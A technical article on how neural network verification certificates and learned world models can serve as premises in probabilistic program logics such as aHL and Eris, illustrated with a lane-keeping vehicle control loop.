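# Using neural network certificates and learned world models as premises in probabilistic program proofs

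## What a probabilistic program logic accepts as a premise

A program logic is a set of rules for proving statements of the form "if this condition holds before the program runs, that condition holds after it". Probabilistic program logics extend these rules to programs that make random choices, and their conclusions include a number, such as a 1% upper bound on the probability that the second condition fails. The rules combine statements about a program's components into a statement about the whole program. A premise is a statement about one component that the larger proof takes as given.

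The premise about a sorting routine comes from its code, and the premise about a random number generator comes from a textbook fact about a distribution. Neither source is usually available for components learned from data. Reading a neural network's weights, for example, does not show when its output is right. Engineers may instead have a certificate, which is a guarantee about the component issued by a verifier or a statistical procedure. It might guarantee that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer, or that the network errs on at most 0.1% of images of a certain kind. Whether such a guarantee can serve as a premise depends on its exact wording and on the exact form of the premises the logic accepts.

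### A control loop with two learned parts

Consider a vehicle that has to stay in its lane for T steps. The following program describes its software and its surroundings together.

```
i ← 0;  ok ← safe(s)
while i < T do
    est ← net(o)            estimate the state from the camera image o
    a ← ctrl(est)           choose an action
    (s, o) ~ W(s, a)        draw the next state and image from the world model
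    ok ← ok and safe(s)     record whether every state so far was safe
    i ← i + 1
```

The arrow assigns a value, and the sign ~ draws one at random. The variable s holds the vehicle's true position, and o holds the corresponding camera image. W is a world model, which gives a probability distribution over the next state and image for each state and action. The network and the controller are deterministic, so the line with W is the only source of randomness in the program. The variable ok records whether the vehicle has stayed in the lane so far. The program needs it because conditions in the simplest logics refer only to the variables' values at one moment, while "stayed in the lane throughout" depends on the vehicle's earlier positions too.

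The aim is to prove that ok is still true at the end, except with some small probability.

### From Hoare triples to the union bound logic

Ordinary Hoare logic works with triples of a precondition Φ, a program c and a postcondition Ψ. For example, the triple with precondition x > 0, program x ← x + 1 and postcondition x > 1 is true because every starting value above 0 leads to a final value above 1. If one program leads from Φ to an intermediate condition and a second leads from that condition to Ψ, then running the first followed by the second leads from Φ to Ψ.

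Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, attached a single number to each triple. They call the logic aHL and write its judgment as

```
⊢_β  c : Φ ⟹ Ψ
```

where β is the failure index. A memory is one complete assignment of values to the program's variables. The judgment is valid if, for every memory m that satisfies Φ, running c from m ends in a memory that violates Ψ with probability at most β. The conditions Φ and Ψ themselves contain no probabilities. They are ordinary formulas about one memory, such as "x is greater than 10", and all the uncertainty goes into the index.

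The main rules are close to Hoare's, with extra arithmetic for β:

| Rule | What one needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Ψ fails with probability at most β when x comes from the distribution d | x ~ d reaches Ψ with index β |
| Sequence | c₁ leads from Φ to Ξ with index β₁, and c₂ from Ξ to Ψ with index β₂ | c₁; c₂ leads from Φ to Ψ with index β₁ + β₂ |
| Conjunction | c reaches Ψ₁ with index β₁ and Ψ₂ with index β₂ | c reaches both with index β₁ + β₂ |
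| Conditional | each branch reaches Ψ with index β | the conditional reaches Ψ with index β |
| Loop | the body preserves a condition I with index β, and the loop runs at most k times | the loop preserves I with index k·β |
| External call | Ψ holds whatever value the call returns | the call reaches Ψ with index 0 |

The additions come from the union bound, by which the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In the soundness proof for the sequence rule, the memory after c₁ lies outside Ξ with probability at most β₁, and the proof counts all those runs as failures. In the remaining runs the memory satisfies Ξ, and c₂ fails with probability at most β₂. This bound applies whichever memory satisfying Ξ c₁ produced, because the second triple holds for all of them.

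The requirement "for every memory" is important because Barthe and colleagues use it to verify interactive algorithms, in which later inputs may depend on earlier outputs. A closed control loop is also interactive in this sense. The network's estimate changes the action, the action changes the position, and the position changes the next image the network receives.

Suppose the proof for the vehicle has three triples available for the loop body. From any memory in which ok holds, the network call produces an estimate within half a metre of the true position, with index β_net. Given such an estimate, the controller picks a suitable action, with index 0 because its code is deterministic. Given a suitable action, the world model's draw leaves the vehicle in its lane, with index β_W. The sequence rule adds the indices, so one pass through the body preserves ok with index β_net + β_W. The loop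 rule also requires a counter that decreases on every pass, and T − i meets this requirement.

If each of the two learned parts contributes 5 in 10 million per step, β is one in a million per step. Over 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, the loop rule gives a bound of 10,000 × 0.000001 = 1%. Independent failures would give 0.995%, so the union bound is only slightly loose here. It becomes looser on longer runs. At a million steps the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, while with independent failures the vehicle would still have a 37% chance of having stayed in its lane. Unbounded running times need another kind of argument, such as a supermartingale certificate, which is a function of the state whose expected value never rises as the system runs.

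### Where outside facts enter

Almost all of that proof is routine. The substantive step is the random-draw rule, whose condition is a claim about a distribution, not a program. Barthe and colleagues call this a semantic condition and introduce it as an axiom for each distribution. In the soundness proof, this rule takes one line because its condition already states the conclusion.

Their standard example is the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Let its mean be μ and let its density fall off as exp(−λ|x − μ|). Then for every β between 0 and 1, a draw x satisfies

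```
|x − μ| ≤ (1/λ) · ln(2/β)
```

except with probability β. With λ = 1, one may assume that the draw lies within 7.6 units of the mean at a price of one in a thousand, or within 14.5 units at a price of one in a million. The proof's author picks the price. Nothing in the rules checks that the draw really follows a Laplace distribution. If the program's noise comes from somewhere else, the derivation remains formally correct and the bound is worthless.

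*Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) automates the choice among such axioms. For a fair coin flip, there are three options: assume heads and add 0.5 to the failure bound, assume tails and add 0.5, or assume nothing and add 0. A solver searches for choices that prove the postcondition while keeping the failure bound within the allowed total. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin flip determines whether a variable y becomes true with probability p or p/2, and y = true counts as failure. The actual failure probability is 0.5p + 0.25p = 0.75p, but the method proves a bound of p because it uses the worse branch's failure probability for both branches.

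In the vehicle example, the line with W is a random draw, so a premise about the world model can be stated directly as an axiom that W(s, a) assigns probability at most β_W to unsafe states whenever the action suits the state. A premise about the network call is less straightforward to state.

### A deterministic network fails with probability 0 or 1

Suppose an engineer tests the network on examples drawn from a distribution D, each an image paired with the true position, and finds that its estimate is off by more than half a metre on 0.1% of them. This measurement does not by itself justify a triple for the network call with index 0.001.

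Call B the set of pairs (s, o) on which the network is wrong, and let "good" mean that the estimate is within half a metre. The command est ← net(o) involves no chance. Started in a memory m, it ends with certainty in the memory that agrees with m except that est now holds net(o). The probability that "good" fails is therefore

```
0   if (s, o) is not in B
1   if (s, o) is in B
```

and no value in between is possible. Validity requires the bound at every memory that satisfies the precondition. If the precondition admits even one pair in B, the smallest valid index is 1. If it admits none, the index is 0. A triple for this command with index 0.001 is true exactly when the same triple with index 0 is true, and the second triple means that the network makes no mistake at all on the inputs in question. Barthe and colleagues note that for deterministic procedures the part of aHL with index 0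 is just standard Hoare logic. The calculation above shows that the indices strictly between 0 and 1 add nothing to it.

The measured 0.1% becomes a valid index once the draw from D is part of the program:

```
⊢_0.001   (s, o) ~ D                  : true ⟹ (s, o) not in B
⊢_0       est ← net(o)                : (s, o) not in B ⟹ good
⊢_0.001   (s, o) ~ D; est ← net(o)    : true ⟹ good
```

The first line is an instance of the random-draw rule, and its axiom is the engineer's measurement. The second line holds by the definition of B. So the error rate comes from the random draw, and the network call still has index 0. We only need to know how much probability D gives B, and don't have to list its members.

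For unreliable hardware, by contrast, the naive reading is correct. Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard introduced the framework Rely in 2013 for programs whose hardware may silently corrupt a result. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) describes Rely as a way for developers to specify tolerable error bounds. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) contains a simple model of such hardware, in which a random exit added to a loop body represents a hardware failure with probability 10⁻⁷ in each iteration. Each iteration draws the failure afresh, regardless of the variables' values, so an index of 10⁻⁷ for one iteration is valid from every memory. Over 10,000 iterations, the indices add up to 0.001.

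A network that errs on one input in ten million can have the same error rate as an unreliable multiplication, but its errors behave quite differently. Running the multiplication twice and comparing the results will catch most faults, but this check doesn't work for the network because it gives the same wrong answer each time it runs on the same image.

### The draw that the loop makes

Just before each network call after the first, the vehicle's program draws from W(s, a), where s and a depend on everything that has happened so far. To use the derivation above inside the loop, we need W(s, a) to give the set B probability at most β_net for every state and action that the precondition allows, which is a much stronger condition than a bound on the average over D.

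Suppose a network is right on every clear image and wrong on every foggy one, and D contains 0.1% foggy images. The measured error rate is then 0.001. But fog persists, so from a foggy state the world model almost always draws another foggy image, and the failure probability from that state is close to 1. A premise for all memories must hold for the foggy ones, so no index much below 1 is valid unless the precondition rules out fog. If it does, the proof must also show that fog does not arise during the run, or account for the probability that it does.

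The induced distribution is the distribution of inputs the network receives when the whole program runs. It changes from step to step and depends on the network. If the probability of B under this distribution were at most ε at every step, the union bound would bound the probability of B occurring during a T-step run by T·ε, without any condition on individual states. aHL does not support this argument because its conditions describe one memory at a time.

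*An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau et al., 2018) presents Ellora, a logic whose assertions are conditions on distributions over memories. In Ellora, the call est ← net(o) can have the precondition "the pair (s, o) has distribution D" and the postcondition "the probability that the estimate is bad is at most 0.001". This triple is valid for the network call alone and matches the engineer's measurement exactly. The precondition makes the assumption about D explicit, but one must still prove that (s, o) has distribution D when the call happens, or at least that B has no more probability than under D. This may be true on the first pass, but there is usually no reason for it to stay true after the controller has acted on one estimate.

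### Averaging the budget instead of adding worst cases

Another weakness of aHL is that its index, which bounds a command's error, is a constant and cannot depend on values the program has computed. A proof must therefore use the worst-case bound for every case. The higher-order union bound logic, which extends the approach to a functional language without recursion, also keeps the error in the index and has some of the same inflexibility.

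*Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) moves the error out of the judgment and into the conditions. In its logic, Eris, a proof starts with a number of error credits, which can be saved, passed to a subroutine or split, as long as the total does not grow. One full credit is enough to prove anything, since a probability is never more than 1. If a proof starts with β credits and establishes Ψ, the probability that the program ends with a result violating Ψ is at most β. The basic version does not count runs that never end as failures, but this does not matter for a loop of T steps.

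The new power comes from the rule for random draws, which lets a proof assign different amounts of credit to different outcomes, provided that the average equals what it held before. For example, if only the heads branch of a fair coin flip can go wrong, a budget of β can become 2β on heads and 0 on tails. In the coin example of Smith and colleagues, a budget of 0.75p becomes p on one side and p/2 on the other, so the proof gets the exact failure probability of 0.75p instead of p. In a loop example from Aguirre and colleagues, a program draws a number n uniformly between 0 and K and then performs n operations that each need a credit of β. A starting budget of β·K/2 suffices, whereas a worst-case count would require β·K.

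For the vehicle, the difference can decide whether a proof gives a nontrivial bound. Suppose the weather is drawn afresh at every step, with fog 1% of the time, and the next image misleads the network with probability 10⁻⁴ in fog and 10⁻⁷ otherwise. Applied one command at a time, the aHL rules add 10⁻⁴ to the error bound at each step, so after 10,000 steps the bound is 1, which is trivial. Eris adds the average, 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1.1 in a million, so the bound for the run is 1.1%.

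The network is still deterministic in Eris, so the credit that est ← net(o) requires is 1 if the pair lies in B and 0 if it does not. The average requirement over a draw from D is 0.001. A proof that starts with 0.001 credits can therefore distribute them over the outcomes of the draw so that it holds a full credit on the bad pairs, where it can then conclude anything, and none on the good pairs, where it needs none. This is the earlier derivation in a different form, and it relies on the same draw. The advantage is that the credit required can vary with the input. This suits certificates that cover some inputs and leave others open, because a proof needs credit only for the open inputs, in proportion to how often they occur.

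Expectation-based reasoning is the oldest and most direct form of averaging. Barthe and colleagues' Ellora paper traces it to Kozen's logic PPDL and the language pGCL. The method takes a function f on final states and works backwards through the program to compute the weakest preexpectation, a function whose value at a starting state m is the expected value of f when the program starts in m. It substitutes the assigned expression for the variable in an assignment, averages over the outcomes of a random draw, and processes the second command of a sequence before the first. If f is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, the weakest preexpectation gives the probability of failure from each starting state. An aHL triple then asserts that this probability is at most β for every starting state that satisfies Φ.

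For the vehicle, let F_k(s, o) be the probability of leaving the lane within the next k steps, starting from a safe state. Then F_0 = 0, and

```
F_k(s, o)  =  average of [ 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise F_(k−1)(s', o') ]
              over (s', o') drawn from W(s, ctrl(net(o)))
```

This is exact, with no loss from a union bound, but it requires knowing what the network does on every image the model can sample, which a certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. An error rate under D doesn't provide a value for the recursion at any particular (s, o). Barthe and colleagues say that expectation-based methods allow mechanical calculation and work well for non-deterministic choices, where no probabilities are available. They find these methods cumbersome when a property involves several probabilities at once, because each expectation needs its own analysis.

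### Continuous distributions

World models often contain Gaussian noise, which some program logics do not cover. aHL, Eris and Ellora handle only discrete distributions, which spread their probability over a countable set of values. Barthe and colleagues say they see no obstacle to a continuous version of Ellora. Expectation-based reasoning is less restricted. Kozen's PPDL already dealt with expected values of general measurable functions, so the expected value after a random draw can be written as an integral.

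A discrete semantics covers any program that actually runs, because computers use floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many. But the facts one wants to import are often theorems about real numbers, which may not hold once values are rounded. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, point out that rounding errors can leak private information from algorithms whose designers proved them private under exact arithmetic.

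Their logic, Continuous-Eris, is the successor of Eris most relevant to learned models. It deals with programs that produce a random real number digit by digit, on demand, which avoids rounding. The rule for a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1 is like the one in Eris, but with an integral instead of a sum. A proof that holds ∫F(x)dx credits before the draw may hold F(r) credits after it, where r is the number drawn. No program ever generates all the digits of r, but a run of k steps can read at most k of them. Liu and colleagues show that it is therefore enough to fix k digits in advance, average over them as a finite sum, and cover the small difference between the sum and the integral with a little extra credit. They verified samplers for the uniform, Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions in the Rocq proof assistant, taking two standard facts about integrals as axioms.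 Other recent work, including *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025), deals with programs that have several threads.

Continuous-Eris also shows what a complete premise about a random component looks like. Liu and colleagues specify a sampler by a rule that holds for every suitable function F: if the proof holds error credit equal to the average of F before the call, it holds credit F(t) after the call returns t. Marionneau and colleagues had already done this for discrete distributions. In the discrete case, setting F to 1 at a single value and 0 elsewhere bounds the probability of that value from above, and swapping the 0 and 1 bounds it from below. If the sampler always terminates, the two bounds determine the distribution exactly. A premise this strong would be desirable for a world model, but data usually support only bounds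 on the probabilities of a few particular events.

### What to ask of a certificate

A statistical certificate has two probabilities, an error level ε and a confidence failure δ, and only ε can become a failure index. ε is the probability, under a stated input distribution D, that the certified property fails on a fresh input. δ is the probability, over the draw of the data, that the certificate is false. Suppose a network gets all 4,603 examples drawn from D right. If its true error level were above 0.001, the probability of this result would be below 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, which is just under 1%. The tester may therefore certify ε = 0.001 with δ = 0.01. In the vehicle proof, the network's share of the failure probability is 5 in 10 million per step. Certifying that level with the same confidence takes 9.2 million examples without a mistake.

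The 1% is δ, a probability over the draw of test images, which happened before the vehicle moved. No line of the program draws those images, so the definition of validity does not cover δ, and the proof has to account for it separately. The same applies to anything else that was random when the certificate was produced but is fixed when the program runs.

One therefore has to check whether the randomness in a certificate's probability comes from the input, the test data, noise that the program adds, or a fault in the machine. One also has to check which inputs the certificate covers. A triple covers every memory that satisfies its precondition, but a certificate may cover only one image and its neighbours, or hold on average over a distribution without a guarantee for any particular image. Finally, one has to check which model the certificate assumes. The vehicle proof is about a program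 that draws its next state from W. If the road behaves differently from W, the triple is still true of the program, but the vehicle may leave its lane more often than the index allows.

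## Local robustness certificates as statements about program states

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output that meets the condition. In the most studied case the set contains everything close to one example x₀. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, writes the property, called local robustness, in a form equivalent to

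```
for all x:   if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r   then   ‖net(x) − net(x₀)‖ ≤ c
```

Here r is the radius, c is the largest acceptable change in output, and the double bars mean distance. For a classifier, the condition is usually that the label stays the same. For images, verifiers mostly measure distance as the largest change in any single pixel value, so the "ball" of radius r is a box in which all pixels may change by up to r at once. The certificate covers every point in that box and involves no probability.

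### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Weighted sums are easy to bound. The difficulty comes from the bend in the ReLU. Consider a tiny network with one input between −1 and 1:

```
net(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
```

Suppose a network computes 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that its output is always positive. The output equals 1.5 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 separately, which gives a lower bound of only −0.5 because it does not account for the fact that x and −x cannot both be large. Linear bound propagation bounds each ReLU by a straight line in x, using ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the output is at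 least 0.5.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose, and the verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU and treats negative and nonnegative inputs to it as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) instead search for a counterexample. They take the network and the negated claim as a list of constraints, and the claim is true if no input satisfies them all. Exact verification is NP-hard, as *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) notes, so running times can grow sharply and a verifier may stop without an answer.

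*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 problems in the regular track of the field's annual competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which perturbed a single pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The people who propose benchmarks also choose the radii and time limits and often filter the examples, so 94% is not the chance of success on a new network.

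### The certificate as a triple

For the lane-keeping vehicle, whose network estimates a position from a camera image, the certificate becomes

```
⊢_0   est ← net(o)  :  ‖o − o₀‖ ≤ r  ⟹  |est − net(o₀)| ≤ c
```

The index is 0 because the certificate has no exceptions. But the loop needs a different postcondition, that the estimate lies within half a metre of the true position s. Suppose an engineer took the test image o₀ at a known position s₀, and the network's estimate there was off by b. Then the estimate for o is within b + c of s₀. To bound the error relative to s, the precondition must also require that the vehicle is within some distance d of s₀. The total error is then at most b + c + d. Images that are close in pixels usually come from positions that are close on the road, but this depends on the camera and the road, and the verifier doesn't check it.

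Certificates for many test images combine into one triple whose precondition is "o lies in at least one certified ball, and the vehicle is near the corresponding position". The sequence rule requires the preceding command, the draw from the world model W(s, a), to establish this precondition. The failure index is then the probability that the draw lands outside all the certified balls.

### Inputs that are physical quantities

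ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, is the standard example of networks with few inputs. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state and returns five scores, the lowest of which determines the turn advisory. The system's designers wrote ten properties, each of which restricts the advisory when the inputs fall within certain ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on a single network, which makes 186 problems. The original verification took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

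Such a box is already a set of program states. The program can test the precondition with a few comparisons, without using a test image or pixel distance.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, take an example of this kind through to a proof about a whole control loop. A car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a cross-wind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The verifier proves that

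```
if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,   then   |net(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
```

The number 1.25 looks arbitrary until one substitutes the car's equations of motion. The next position then equals the change in wind, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the expression net(x, y) + 2x − y. Its distance from the centre of the road is therefore less than

```
1  +  2 × 0.25  +  0.25  +  1.25  =  3
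```

which is exactly half the width of the road. The next sensor reading is then at most 3.25, so the precondition holds again at the next step, and by induction the car never leaves the road. The network's tolerance is whatever the wind and the sensor leave over from the 3 metres.

This proof allows any wind behavior within the limit. If a world model drew the change in wind from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, the change would exceed 1 in magnitude with probability 5.7 in 10 million per step. Over 10,000 steps, the loop rule would bound the probability of failure at 0.57%, and all of that would come from the random-draw rule. A verified network should fit into a probabilistic proof this way, and it does here because the network takes positions as input.

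### Camera images

Certificates for image networks have the same form. Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The table shows three of them, each tested on 10,000 images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label is constant over the whole ball.

| Images | Radius (brightness levels out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
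|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The 66% figure is the probability that a verifier run on a fresh image would succeed, not the probability that the image falls into an already certified region. Those regions are balls around old images, and a new image almost never lies in one.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a camera photographs the same scene twice, and sensor noise shifts every pixel value by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of two levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Each stays within two levels with probability 0.68, and all of them do with probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹. With a radius of eight levels, the probability that all of them stay within it rises to 82%. At the same radius, it is below one in ten thousand for the 150,528 values that the competition's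 largest network reads. These figures assume that nothing in the scene moved. Once the vehicle has driven on, the edges in the picture shift, and a pixel next to an edge can change by dozens of levels.

MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, certifies image classifiers against small camera movements, of the order of 10⁻⁵ metres and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees, instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Camera movements seem much closer to what the vehicle needs, but a vehicle at 10 metres per second travels 10⁻⁵ metres in a microsecond. Covering one kilometre of road would take 50 million of these certificates for a single lateral position, heading and state of the light.

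The world model's draw therefore lands in the certified region with probability close to zero, so the smallest valid index for the draw is close to 1. The triple for the network call is true but of little use in the proof.

### Running the verifier on the live image

The program can get around this by calling the verifier itself, on the image that has just arrived:

```
est ← net(o)
if stable(net, o, r, c) then use est
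                        else use a fallback, such as braking
```

The check succeeds only if the verifier proves that no image within r of o changes the output by more than c. A proof may then assume this bound, with index 0, in the first branch, whatever distribution o came from. Engineers have used run-time guards similarly, for example on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

The guard establishes only that the estimate is stable, and a stable estimate can be wrong. A network that outputs "centre of the lane" for every image passes the check at every radius. To prove correctness, we need another premise, and the most natural one limits how much the image is disturbed. Suppose that each position s has a clean image g(s), and that the camera delivers this image with every pixel changed by at most r. The delivered image o is then within r of g(s), so if the guard accepts o, the estimates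 for the two images differ by at most c. An accepted estimate can therefore be wrong by more than b + c only if the estimate for the clean image is wrong by more than b.

This is a gain because the argument holds for any disturbance within the radius, including one that an adversary picks after seeing everything else. The proof still requires the rate at which the network errs on clean images from every state the loop can reach, and the guard does not provide it.

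The guard must also be fast. The verifiers in the table had up to 1,000 seconds per image, but a loop running at ten steps per second leaves a tenth of a second. Simple bound propagation is quick but proves less. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry that propagates bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. The vehicle enters its fallback whenever the check fails, and the fallback needs its own safety proof. Randomized smoothing is another option for large networks. It certifies a noise-averaged version of the network by sampling, but the certificate has some probability of being false.

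### Between the physical state and the network's input

These difficulties stem from what Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the embedding gap. People state safety requirements in metres and seconds, but the network works on normalised vectors. An embedding e turns the physical quantities into a vector, the network f maps it to another vector, and an unembedding u turns that back into a meaningful output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the proof into three parts. The verifier proves a property of f alone. A second lemma translates this into a property of the composition u ∘ f ∘ e, and a third shows that the surrounding program is safe with any component that has the translated property. Komendantskaya calls programs that come with all three proofs "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code".

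Neither network verifiers nor interactive theorem provers are usually well suited to the middle lemma. Network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary embedding code, and interactive theorem provers, in which people write proofs that a computer checks, work poorly for properties over thousands of inputs. Vehicle is a specification language built for this step. In the cross-wind example, the embedding is (x + 4)/8, which maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto values from 0 to 1. The user writes the limit as 3.25 metres, and Vehicle's compiler converts it to 0.90625 in the queries for Marabou, an SMT-style verifier. The compiler also produces a file for the theorem prover Agda, in which the network appears as an unknown function and the verified property as a fact about it.

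That file contains a premise in the program-logic sense. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves the cross-wind theorem in all four provers. In Rocq, it also proves safety over unlimited time for a medical device with a neural controller and continuous dynamics. The Rocq export is the most relevant to probabilistic proofs because Continuous-Eris, the logic of error credits for continuous distributions, is also formalised in Rocq, though someone would still have to connect the export to that logic.

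All this requires an embedding we can write down. For a camera, the embedding is the process that turns a road, a position and the light into a picture, and nobody has a formula for it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues therefore say that Vehicle is not currently easy to apply to computer vision.

An image generator is a learned substitute for the missing formula. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator G takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four further numbers z that control the surroundings, and produces an image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the distance that went in. With the lane vehicle's network in second place, and the position s in place of the distance, the triple would be

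```
⊢_0   o ← G(s, z); est ← net(o)  :  s in I and z in Z  ⟹  |est − s| ≤ 0.5
```

where I and Z are the certified ranges. Unlike a pixel ball, this compares the estimate with the true position, so it proves correctness. Its precondition is about program states, provided that the world model makes its images with G. If the program draws z at random, the random-draw rule charges for values outside Z.

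This approach relies on the strong assumption that cameras produce only images the generator can produce. Images generated from five numbers form a five-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a real photograph practically never lies exactly on it. One could allow a pixel radius around each generated image and measure how often real photographs fall within it. In the benchmark, the second network is the discriminator used to train the generator, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about real roads. The specifications also cover only small ranges of each input.

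Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues proposed perception contracts in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). A perception contract starts from the controller rather than the image, and states how accurate the estimates must be for the controller to meet the safety requirement. For the lane vehicle, one would ask which estimates, at each true position, lead to an action that keeps the vehicle in its lane. In the middle of the lane, an error of a metre may do no harm. Near the left edge, an estimate too far to the left is harmless because the controller then steers right, but an estimate too far to the right is dangerous. The network only has to give an estimate that is harmless for the true position, which is a weaker requirement than being accurate to half a metre everywhere. Fewer images therefore count as failures, so the measured error rate falls without any change to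 the network. A robustness certificate does not show that the network meets the contract on fresh images, so separate evidence is still needed for that.

### Verifiers that take a distribution

Some verifiers start from a probability distribution D over the inputs and prove a lower bound L on the probability that the output is good. Their result has the right shape for a failure index:

```
⊢_(1−L)   o ~ D; est ← net(o)  :  true  ⟹  good
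```

Wang and Tsiotras obtain such bounds by branch and bound, which the tiny network above can illustrate. Let x be a standard Gaussian, cut off at −5 and 5, and suppose we want the probability that 1.5 − |x| is positive. Over this wide range, the straight-line bounds only show that the output is at least −3.5, so the proven lower bound on the probability is 0. After a split at x = 0, the network is 1.5 − x on the right half, which is positive for x below 1.5 and contributes a probability of 0.433. The left half contributes the same amount, and the total of 0.866 is exact. BaB-prob does this for many ReLUs at once. It adds up the lower and upper bounds over all the cases and keeps splitting the case with the widest gap between them.

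In theory, the method always reaches a correct answer on ReLU networks. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities of the individual cases by random sampling, because exact computation takes too long in high dimensions. They report a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems, so these certificates also have a small probability δ of being wrong. Within two minutes, the better of their two variants settled every test problem for a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024, and 33% for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, an older method that splits up the input space settled 92% of the problems, compared with 48% for theirs.

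These results fall short for the vehicle in two ways. First, the experiments test whether the output is good with probability at least 95%. A certificate at that threshold gives an index of 0.05 per step, which adds up to 1 after twenty steps, whereas the network's share of the budget was 5 in 10 million per step. Second, the distribution is Gaussian noise around one correctly classified input, so the certificate, like one for a pixel ball, does not cover an image from the next bend in the road.

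*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses bound propagation to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. When the inputs are independent Gaussians, the probability of a box is easy to compute because it is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a good output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. For one ACAS Xu property on nine of the networks, the lower bounds lie between 0.913 and 0.985, after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. On network 3-1, the probability of a good output is between 0.923 and 0.972. A proof can therefore use an index of 0.077 for this draw, and no proof could soundly use one below 0.028. For a rocket-landing controller with nine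 inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the gap between the bounds ranges from 0.08 to 0.65.

The list of boxes is more useful to a program proof than the final number. A safe box is safe under every distribution, because the verifier has checked all its points. If the mean of the Gaussian depends on the vehicle's state, as it does in a loop, one can keep the boxes and recompute their probabilities for each mean. A proof in aHL would have to assume the worst mean that the precondition allows, while a proof with error credits could use a different amount of credit in each state. Related methods accept a probability box, a pair of curves that bound an unknown cumulative distribution function from below and above. The results of these methods hold for every distribution between the curves, which suits a world model that is only an estimate.

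### What the proof assumes about the verifier

A certificate with index 0 is only as reliable as the verifier that issued it. If the verifier returned a wrong result, the premise may be false on every run, and no failure index can account for that.

One source of mistakes is that many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every operation. Daggitt and colleagues note that networks in practice use between 4 and 32 bits per number, and they call handling this mismatch an open problem. Because of the mismatch, the competition's rules let a counterexample refute another tool's claimed proof only if the network's computed output violates the property exactly. If the output is only within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets its points, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same problem and both receive full marks.

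The obvious way to allow for rounding is to leave a margin. For a tolerance of 0.5 metres, one can verify 0.49 and show separately that rounding changes the estimate by less than a centimetre. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

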